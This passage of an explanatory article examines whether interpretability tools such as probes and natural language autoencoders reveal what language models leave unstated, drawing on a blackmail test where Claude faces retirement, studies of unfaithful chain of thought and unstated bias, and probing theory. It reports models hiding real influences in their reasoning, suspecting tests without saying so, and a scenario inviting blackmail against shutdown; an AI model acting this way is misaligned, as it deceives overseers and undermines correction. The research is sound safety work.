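# Testing Whether Interpretability Tools Reveal What a Language Model Does Not Say

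## The claim that a model holds information it does not state

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internals as well as its output. Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Researchers often justify studying their internals by claiming that these contain information the model's writing leaves out, such as a hidden aim, an unstated plan, or a suspicion that the conversation is a test.

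In one of its safety tests, Anthropic puts its model Claude in a simulated setting where it learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to retire it and is having an affair. The test checks whether Claude will blackmail him. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declines, and its reasoning never mentions that the scene might be staged. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) applied a tool to the numbers the model computed during the run, and the output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". What evidence would show that the tool is right?

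### What the tools read

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, dozens in a large model. At each layer, the model uses that token and the ones before it to compute a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. After the last layer, the model turns its numbers into probabilities for the next token. The program draws a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A ten-word sentence produces several hundred activations that the reader doesn't see.

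Many recent models also write before they answer. This working text, the chain of thought, consists of ordinary tokens, and it looks like an account of how the model got to its answer. The prompt, the chain of thought and the response together make up the transcript. (For closed models, outsiders usually get a summary of the chain of thought instead of the thing itself, which will matter below.)

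In a trivial sense, activations always hold more than the text does, because the model computes thousands of numbers for each word. It computes all of them from the text and its weights, which are the numbers fixed in training. It is a separate and much harder question whether the activations contain anything that a careful reader of the text could not have worked out.

Researchers use four kinds of tools to try to interpret activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and uses the sum as evidence for a label such as "this prompt is a test". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into a few features from a large learned dictionary. A verbalizer is a second language model that takes an activation as input and describes it in words. Attribution methods estimate how much each internal component contributed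 to a particular part of the output.

The tool in the Kyle case is a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a type of verbalizer. The verbalizer is trained together with a second model, which must reconstruct the activation from the verbalizer's description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second model reconstruct the activation closely.

### Why people look inside at all

The usual reason for this claim is that a model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023. They planted cues in prompts, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, and the models followed the cues but never mentioned them in their explanations. Chen and colleagues later planted hints in prompts for two models that reason at length before answering. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged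 it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested the same six kinds of hint on twelve open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Researchers disagree about how much an unmentioned hint proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint played no part in reaching it. Hint tests have also become less useful because recent models often ignore the hints, which leaves no influence to acknowledge. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) notes this problem and sets out a different kind of test.

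They asked models for the single most accurate estimate of quantities that nobody knows offhand, such as the number of black spots on all living giraffes. A note described a bet in which the user and a friend would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A matching set of prompts swapped the two causes. The threshold was the median of the model's own answers without the note, so if the bet had no effect, about half the estimates should favor the good cause. The bias score is 2(p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates that favored the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning about 90% of their estimates favored the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, or 58%.

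Gemini often admitted in its written reasoning that it was aiming for the good side, while Claude mostly denied it. In one run, where the good cause required an answer below 40 million, Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, and its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. The reasoning available for that run was a summary, but the team also examined raw reasoning from Opus 4.8 and found that it almost never acknowledged the influence.

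The results are more mixed for a more ordinary question than the bet about giraffe spots. Claude models put a lower probability on the AI bubble bursting when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user named another company. Their reasoning often mentioned the conflict of interest without stating whether it had affected the estimate. Betley and colleagues developed most of these tasks by trying them on Claude first, so the results are a poor basis for ranking companies. They are still strong evidence that current frontier models leave real influences out of their reasoning.

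People reasonably cite results like these as a reason to look inside models, but the results came from the models' text alone. Betley and colleagues compared answers across prompts that differed in one respect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the same idea for loan, hiring and admissions decisions. One language model proposes factors that might matter, and the pipeline edits each factor into and out of the applications and flags those that shift decisions without appearing in the stated reasons. Over 2,500 applications, editing the applicant's religious affiliation moved Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 percentage points in favor of minority religions. Where the decision flipped, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses, so this cause usually went unstated.

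Such comparisons show that a model leans one way over many runs, but Betley and colleagues say explicitly that they cannot tell whether any particular answer was biased. The comparisons therefore cannot settle the Kyle case, which is a single transcript. If reading activations can offer something that clever prompting lacks, single transcripts are a good place to look for it.

### Three claims in one sentence

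"The model suspects a test but does not say so" combines three claims. "Suspects" here means that the model has an internal state that represents the situation as a test, and implies nothing about experience. The presence claim is that this state is present in the activations. The added-information claim is that an observer can learn something from the tool that the text and ordinary questioning would not reveal. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) similarly call information privileged when inspecting the internals gives access to it and black-box methods, such as prompting, do not. The use claim is that the state influences what the model does.

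Any of these could hold in the Kyle case while the others fail. Presence may well hold, because a retirement, an affair and an obvious opening for blackmail make a contrived story, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction may represent it as staged. Most people who read the prompt would also see it as staged, so they would learn nothing from the tool. And the model might have declined to blackmail Kyle even if it had represented the scene as real.

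A tool could also add information when the state it describes is absent, though this is less obvious. Suppose the activation represents only that the text resembles a thriller, and the verbalizer, a language model with its own knowledge, describes it as being about a test. The description is false. But if such descriptions appear mainly on prompts where the model then behaves unusually well, an observer can still use the tool to predict behavior they could not predict without it.

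The use claim partly depends on the presence claim, because a state has to exist somewhere in the model before it can influence anything. But the tool reads only one layer at chosen tokens. The suspicion could influence the model at a different layer and be missing from the activation that the tool read, in which case the specific presence claim would be false. The suspicion could also be the reason Kyle was safe even if the model would have reported it in reply to a plain question, in which case the tool would add nothing.

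Which claim matters depends on the decision. Somebody deciding whether to trust the blackmail test needs to know whether the use claim is true, because the result stands if the suspicion made no difference to the refusal. Somebody deciding whether to pay for the tool needs to know whether the added-information claim is true. Showing that the information is present in the model is not enough for either decision. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models represented, what they wrote and how they responded to altered activations, and found that these measurements can disagree.

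### What "does not say" can mean

The weakest reading is that the model's response to the user leaves something out. This is common and calls for no special tool, since the missing information may appear in the chain of thought. In Young's experiment, a keyword count found acknowledgment of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning and about 28.6% of the answers. These rates are rough, since Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall figures spread across 12.9 percentage points, but the gap between reasoning and answers is much larger than that spread.

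On a stricter reading, the information is not stated anywhere in the transcript, as in the Kyle transcript. Even then, it may be easy to spot. In the giraffe run, the model never says it is biased, but its estimates fall until they pass the threshold, and anyone who reads the reasoning with the bet in mind can see this. To add anything, a tool that detected this bias in the activations would have to do better than that reader, who has only the same text.

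In practice, readers also cannot tell from a summary what the full transcript contains. Betley and colleagues found that the summaries of Opus 4.8's reasoning were more candid than the raw text. The summaries sometimes left out assertions of honesty, and sometimes included an effect of the donation threshold that was not explicit in the raw reasoning.

On the strictest reading of the claim, no black-box method would bring the information out, including asking the model afterwards, varying the prompt, or resampling (running the model again from the same starting point). A suspicion that the model writes down in three runs out of a hundred is missing from most transcripts, but resampling a hundred times can reveal it. Resampling can also start partway through a run. *Thought Branches* (2025) restarts models at different points in their reasoning to pinpoint how the sentences that a hint encourages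 shift the answer.

Asking the model takes less work, and sometimes it is enough. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a UK AI Security Institute finding that Opus 4.6 brought up tests unprompted less often than its predecessor but identified them more often when asked. So its failure to mention a test did not show that it was unable to identify one.

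A "yes" to such a question is still hard to interpret. The question is new input, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it lets the model combine cues it had not combined while it was answering. They also note that the method depends on an honest reply. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* adds that conversation alone cannot distinguish a real report of an internal state from a confabulation, a fluent statement that is not based on any such state. The model's reply is therefore poor evidence for the presence claim, but asking is still necessary to test the added-information claim. If the answer to a one-line question predicts what the observer cares about as well as the tool does, the tool has added no information, however the model produced that answer.

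### Nobody can look up the answer

This is difficult because there is no record of what the model believed about Kyle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe the model's true belief in this transcript. In its plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic also acknowledges that it is easy to catch an invented detail about the text but not one about the model's reasoning.

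Anthropic wrote the scene as a test, but that label does not show whether the model represented it as one. Donnelly and colleagues make this point about both tests and ordinary use: a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and an ordinary user may be trying out a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

An NLA's training score does not help much either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, not that it describes the activation truthfully. A tool's failure to mention a concept is just as hard to interpret. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied verbalizers that answer questions about activations, and found some that failed to name a concept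 that a probe could still detect inside the verbalizer.

Every test therefore replaces the belief with something people can check. Some tests use the known label of a prompt or the facts in a text that a description should match. Others use the change in output after researchers alter an activation, a secret they trained into the model beforehand, or the model's later behavior. Still others use the direction in which a tool's readings move when researchers make a prompt look more or less like a test.

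## How to define and measure information missing from the output

Each of these tests needs a standard for when a tool has given an observer new information. The usual definition of information, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, seems to rule this out. A model computes its activations from the text and its fixed weights, so anyone who has both could repeat the computation and get the same numbers. For that person, the activations contain no information beyond the text, so no tool could add anything to the Kyle transcript, however well it worked.

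The argument is correct, but it applies only to an observer with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of the model. Real observers have neither, and a tool could help with either limitation.

### Why an activation adds nothing to the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this argument to probes. Researchers were training probes on BERT, an early language model, to find out whether its activations encoded grammar, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. Pimentel and colleagues proposed measuring this with mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

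I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the grammatical label and R is the activation. The entropy H(T) measures how uncertain someone is about the label before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) measures how uncertain they still are after seeing it.

By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on data can increase the information the data hold about something else. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot hold more information about the grammar than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues also assumed that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations hold as much information about the grammar as the sentence does. The same would be true of an untrained network with random weights if it also gave every sentence different activations.

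They concluded that people would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about BERT. However, their own measurements did not fit the theorem. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. In theory, BERT's activations hold at least as much information as these lists, because the word can be recovered from the activation. But the estimated information about parts of speech was lower for BERT in six of the eleven languages they tested.

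Pimentel and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. Their probes measured what a certain kind of classifier could learn from a certain dataset, which is not the quantity in the theorem. They left a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" to future work.

### Information an observer can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information in a way that accounts for the observer's computational limits. It gives the example of intercepted enemy messages in code. In Shannon's sense, the coded messages hold as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded ones, since unlimited computation would break the code. But a real reader can use only the decoded messages.

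Their definition starts with a set 𝒱 of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor takes an observation X, or nothing at all (written ∅), and gives a probability for each possible value of Y. The conditional entropy H_𝒱(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the set can achieve, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in surprise from seeing X:

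I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y | ∅) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

If 𝒱 contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information again. With a smaller set, computation can increase it.

Suppose a prompt contains two unrelated yes/no facts, each as likely as not, and the label is whether they match. A linear classifier that receives the two facts as numbers cannot do better than a coin flip, so its usable information is zero. Now suppose the model has worked out whether they match and stored the result as one number in its activation. The same classifier can read off that number and gains a full bit. The two facts determined the label all along. As *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a step like this creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. (It is also possible to limit the data that the observer learns from instead of the predictors. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic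 Probing* (2021) takes this route, and its measure does not obey the data-processing inequality either.)

How much an activation adds to a text therefore depends on the reader. The NLA's description would add a lot for a filter that searches the Kyle transcript for the word "test", but little for an attentive person. This makes it easy to make a tool look better than it is by comparing it with a weak reader.

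The observer also usually has something to go on already. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended usable information to this case. If B is what the observer already has, an activation R adds

I_𝒱(R → Y | B) = H_𝒱(Y | B) − H_𝒱(Y | B, R)

For the added-information claim, B would be the transcript and the model's replies to any further questions. Hewitt and colleagues estimate the quantity by training one predictor on B and the activation, and another on B with zeros in place of the activation. The difference between the predictors' scores is what the activation contributes.

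A more common method trains one probe on the activation alone and another on B alone, and compares them. This penalizes the activation for everything it leaves out. An activation that encoded only a hidden suspicion would do badly, even though it would be what a safety researcher was looking for. The two methods can also give different figures in practice. For the top layer of ELMo, another early model, the common method gave an estimate of 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech beyond what the word alone provided, and the conditional method gave 0.20.

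### Information about the model

A tool could help for two reasons. The observer has limited computing power, and may also not know the model's weights, or may have them in a file but be unable to tell what they do. Pimentel and colleagues could ignore the second reason because their labels were facts about sentences, but it matters in a safety test because the questions are about the model.

Suppose two copies of a model decide on loans. One has learned to go by income and the other by postcode, and an observer does not know which copy is running. Both copies approve one applicant's loan and give the same reasons. The observer cannot tell from the transcript which copy wrote it, but might be able to tell from an activation. If the two copies were equally likely, the activation could supply up to one bit of information in Shannon's sense, which even an observer with unlimited computing power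 could not get from the transcript.

Li and colleagues call this kind of information privileged, meaning that it is available from the model's internals but not from prompting. They adapt the term from philosophy, where knowledge of an agent's state is privileged if other people cannot observe that state directly. A verbalizer's description can also draw on the input text or on the verbalizer's own knowledge of the world. Li and colleagues found that a model given only the text did as well as the verbalizers on some benchmarks from earlier work, so high scores on those benchmarks are not evidence of privileged information.

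A label computed from a model's activations may still be predictable from the input text, so predicting it is not enough to show that a model can report its own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows this by re-examining an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who sorted sentences into two groups according to a value computed from a Llama model's activations. The model learned from examples to predict which group a new sentence belonged to, and Ji-An and colleagues took this as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the token embeddings, the fixed numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, and these classifiers matched or beat the model. When they repeated the experiment with groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the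 larger group.

Singh and colleagues require that the labels depend on something that cannot be recovered from the input alone. Because of the data-processing argument, no label could literally meet this condition for an observer who knew the weights. In practice, the condition has to mean that a stated kind of predictor, such as their classifiers on embeddings, cannot recover the label.

Li and colleagues' definition similarly depends on how much questioning counts as black-box access. If a model suspects something but seldom writes it down, the suspicion is privileged when testers read only one transcript, but not when they resample heavily. With unlimited access, no information about the model's behavior would be privileged, since anyone could find out how it responds to a prompt by sending the prompt. A tool can still help if there are too many prompts to try, or if nobody knows which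 ones matter.

A claim about privileged information should therefore specify a limit on the effort an outsider may use to get the same information, and one option is to measure that effort in computation. Singh and colleagues cite a proposal by Song and colleagues that a model should get credit for introspection only if its reports are more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The same rule would suit interpretability tools, by comparing what a tool finds with what people would find by prompting with the same amount of computation.

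### A ceiling on what a tool can add

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions of a model's behavior. The Pando benchmark consists of models trained to follow hidden rules for yes/no decisions, and the observer predicts their decisions on new inputs.

In the proof, D is the record of queries already put to the model, with its answers. V is the explanation that the model gives when prompted for one, and has nothing to do with the 𝒱 in usable information. W is the output of the interpretability tool, X is a new input, and Y is the model's answer to it, either 0 or 1. Acc*(D, V) is the highest accuracy that any predictor of Y could reach from D, V and X. Acc*(D, V, W) is the highest accuracy for a predictor that sees W as well. The result is

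0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term under the root, I(Y; W | D, V, X), is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much, on average, the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the record, the explanation and the new input. The unit is the nat, which is based on natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The gain cannot be negative because the ideal predictor can ignore W. For the upper limit, suppose that this predictor gives "yes" a probability of p before it receives the tool's output and q afterwards. It always picks the likelier answer, so its probability of being right is ½ + |p − ½| before and ½ + |q − ½| after. These differ by at most |q − p|, the change in the probability of "yes".

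The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the shift |q − p| by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in nats of how far the new prediction has moved from the old one. The last step averages this bound over all cases. An average of square roots is never greater than the square root of the average (Jensen's inequality), and the average divergence is exactly the conditional mutual information.

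A little information can therefore improve accuracy substantially. If the tool's output carries 0.02 nats about the answer, half of that is 0.01, the square root is 0.1, and the gain is at most 10 percentage points. This limit is nearly reachable, since a signal that raises the best guess from 50% to 60% correct carries 0.0201 nats. Conversely, a true gain of 4.7 percentage points requires at least 2 × 0.047², or about 0.0044 nats.

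When the model explains its rule fully and truthfully, the answer follows from V and X, so the information term is zero and no tool can improve on the explanation. If an experiment still finds a benefit, the observer without the tool was not making full use of the explanation. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. A tool can appear to reveal something internal when better questioning would have brought it out.

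The formula gives only an upper bound on the accuracy gain, and a tool's output can carry information without improving accuracy at all. Suppose the ideal predictor is 90% sure of "yes", and the tool's output moves it to 80% half the time and 100% the other half. The output carries about 0.075 nats, for which the formula allows a gain of up to 19 percentage points. But the predictor guesses "yes" in both cases, so its accuracy stays at 90%. An observer who cared about the level of risk would still want to know whether the probability was 80% or 100%.

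The bound also assumes an ideal predictor, which nobody has. The 4.7-point gain came from the best tool in Pando when the models had no training in explaining themselves, but two language models made the predictions. A program that took a majority vote over decision trees, using the same ten examples and no tool, beat those language models' no-tool score by 2.1 points. An ideal predictor would have done at least as well as that program, so part of the tool's gain may have come from helping the language models use examples they already had. The measured gain therefore does not prove that the tool carried 0.0044 nats. A tool could also carry plenty of information that those language models failed to use.

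### Knowledge that a model does not express

The most direct measurement of the gap between the information a model holds and what it expresses uses ordinary facts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). Each model received about 1,700 questions on who a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which record label represented a musician.

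They defined knowledge by ranking, because a single answer can depend on chance or on the wording of the question. For each question, they took a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and paired every correct answer with every wrong one. The model's knowledge, K, is the share of these pairs in which a given scoring method gives the correct answer the higher score, with 1 meaning perfect knowledge.

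This let them compare scoring methods that use different sources. An external method can use only the model's token probabilities. They tried the probability that the model produces the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model replies "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is right. Their internal method was a linear probe on the model's activations as it processed the question and answer. They say a model has hidden knowledge if the internal method's average K is statistically significantly higher than that of every external method.

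The researchers sampled 1,000 candidate answers to each question and had another language model mark each one right or wrong. If the samples didn't include the recorded correct answer, they added it.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses", the recorded answer, a probability close to zero. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's probability of producing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, asking Gemma to check each answer ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. But the probe's estimate of the probability that "Volvo Buses" was correct was only 0.465. Perfect knowledge in this sense means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, even if the probe rates a correct answer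 as more likely wrong than right.

The probe's K was higher than that of the best external method in all twelve combinations of model and question type, by an average of 40% overall, 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external method was always to ask the model to check the answer. Llama's gap was small mainly because it could identify many answers as correct that it was unlikely to produce, so asking it to check answers revealed much of the information missing from its output.

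For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required that no sample contain a correct answer in any wording. These cases matter for the strictest meaning of "does not say" because even extensive resampling did not produce the answers.

The practical benefit was smaller. Average accuracy was 21.2% for the model's default answer and 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 samples. Adding the true answer to the candidates raised accuracy to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

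In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues had already used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers a model generated. Gekhman and colleagues consider this early evidence of the same effect. They point out that most earlier probes classified single statements as true or false, which a probe can do by detecting the model's uncertainty. Knowing that an answer is wrong does not require knowing the right one. Ranking many answers to the same question is a harder test, because the model's general uncertainty about the question affects all the answers.

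### Is the comparison fair?

The probe was trained on 2,000 questions, each with one answer marked right and one marked wrong, while the three external methods had no training. Some of the gap could therefore come from the training rather than from the activations.

Gekhman and colleagues took several steps to keep the probe from learning the facts themselves. They removed any training question that also appeared in the test. For questions about marriages, they also removed overlaps where a person was the subject of one question and the answer to another. They chose facts that are hard to guess, such as whom someone married, which has billions of possible answers, compared with about 200 for a capital city. They trained the probe mainly on questions that the model could answer, pairing its correct answer with a wrong one it had also produced, so that the probe would learn to distinguish between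 answers instead of detecting whether the model knew the subject. They did not test whether other training data would have caused that problem. Halving the training data made little difference to the probe's performance.

A bias toward answers the model finds likely does not explain all of the probe's success. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probability gave an accuracy of 22.3%, compared with the probe's 23.7%. Such a bias also cannot explain the answers that the model never produced, because the probe's correct training examples were all the model's default answers, and favoring likely answers would have counted against the rare ones.

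These controls make it unlikely that the probe was repeating facts from its training, but they don't rule out that it learned more general patterns. For example, the same record label can be the right answer to many questions, so a trained probe could learn which labels are common answers, while an untrained method could not. This explanation is weaker for marriages, where answers seldom repeat, and the probe outperformed the untrained method there too.

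The definition requires the best possible external method, but the experiment tried only three. A better external method would shrink the gap and a better internal method would widen it, so the 40% is neither an upper nor a lower limit. One could make a closer comparison, suggested by Hewitt and colleagues' method, by training one scorer on the external scores and the activations, and another on the external scores with zeros in place of the activations, using the same marked answers for both. Both scorers would have the same chance to learn which answers are common, but only one would have access to the model's internals.

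## Linear probes and the confounds in their training data

The probe for hidden facts had a clear target, because a company either makes a certain bus or doesn't. Nobody has a comparable record of when a model suspects it is being tested or intends to deceive, so researchers have to pick examples they think contain that state and examples they think don't. The probe then learns whatever separates the two groups.

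### Training and reading a probe

Suppose the label is 1 for test prompts and 0 for ordinary ones. Researchers run each prompt through the target model and save the activation h at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. A logistic probe turns this activation into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, b is a constant, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average negative log probability that the probe assigns to the correct labels, and leaves the target model unchanged.

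To use the probe, researchers choose a threshold and flag every activation that scores above it. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more positive cases. Balanced accuracy, which is measured at one threshold, is the average of the share of positive cases flagged and the share of negative cases left unflagged. Another common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold and is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. For both measures, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

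A high probe score shows that a linear function of the activations predicts the label, but not that the model represents the state the label names. The probe may have learned the task from its training examples, using the activations only to identify the input. Or it may have found another feature that correlates with the label in the training data.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe has learned the task itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo's activations. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "run" draws tag 12, it has tag 12 both in "a morning run" and in "they run". Grammar is no help with such tags, so a probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag.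 They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network could have achieved much of its real-task score by memorizing words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on the real task and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

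Selectivity also depends on the activations. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read, which helps a probe memorize random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels comes from the probe alone. If it did, the probe should be able to learn those labels from any representation.

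The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but this inference is unjustified when another feature accompanies the label. A probe that detected multiple-choice layout instead of the target property could still be highly selective, since layout is much easier to read from activations than random labels are.

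Researchers can design a control for a confound they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a chain of thought will lead to the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The control probes learned from labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position does not fully explain their success. The control does not rule out confounds that the researchers did not suspect.

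### Searching for beliefs without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and does the same for "No", so that the probe does not simply detect which word comes last. It then trains a logistic probe to minimize, over all the questions,

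[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two texts being true. The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalizes indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 cost 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth has this structure and that few other features of a language model do.

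Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was correct on 71.2% of questions. The models' own answers were correct on 67.2%, after correcting for their bias toward one option, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one to make the models answer wrongly more often. This did not work on most models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, as one would expect if CCS were detecting knowledge that the model had stopped expressing.

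Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the training objective does not favor knowledge over other yes/no properties. A probe can get the best possible score by tracking any such property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe gives the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the objective are then zero for every question.

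The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance, and many runs perfectly separated the prompts by their last word. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, CCS found her opinion and not the reviewer's. This prompt also stated that everyone copies Alice's answers, so agreeing with her was a natural way to continue the text. A standard method that looks for the direction of greatest variation, with no consistency requirement, made similar predictions to CCS. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that all these methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

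The reviews' own sentiment still formed a visible but weaker grouping in the activations. The experiments therefore show that the method cannot pick out the knowledge, but not that the knowledge was missing. Someone without labels could not tell which feature the method had found. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attempts a fix based on the same diagnosis, that the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" may not be knowledge.

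Labels alone do not solve the problem. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and an earlier probe by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA 30B, and found that both "fail to generalize in very basic ways". They also describe these tests in the post *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. They argue that such methods are unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs.

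### Models that give wrong answers on cue

One response is to build models whose wrong answers follow a known rule. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high when the prompt names Bob. The researchers trained eight models on each of twelve datasets, for a total of 96.

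A probe trained only on Alice's prompts could learn to read the truth or to read what the model is about to answer, since the two agree there. On Bob's prompts they disagree, and probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth. Mallen and colleagues measured this as

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and the ceiling from one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method, a labeled logistic probe on pairs of texts like those in CCS, recovered 89% of this gap. It recovered 75% when it trained on Alice's easy questions and faced Bob's hard ones. The average floor there was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so 75% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. CCS recovered 54% with the same training questions, and only 15% when it trained on all the questions without labels, as its designers intended.

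The model might represent the truth in Bob's prompts only because computing Bob's answer requires it. This could be the case for addition, where Bob's rule starts from the correct sum. But in another task, judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word like "not". The best method recovered 86% of the gap on that task, compared with 81% on addition, so the truth was still readable when Bob's answer didn't depend on it.

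This is strong evidence for the presence claim in these models, but much weaker evidence for the added-information claim, because anyone could get the correct answer in plain text by replacing "Bob" with "Alice" in the prompt.

### Evaluation awareness or benchmark format

Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages. The two differ in layout and tone as well as in whether they are tests. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated these differences with a two-by-two design that crosses a prompt's origin (a test or ordinary use) with its format (a rigid benchmark template or free-form text).

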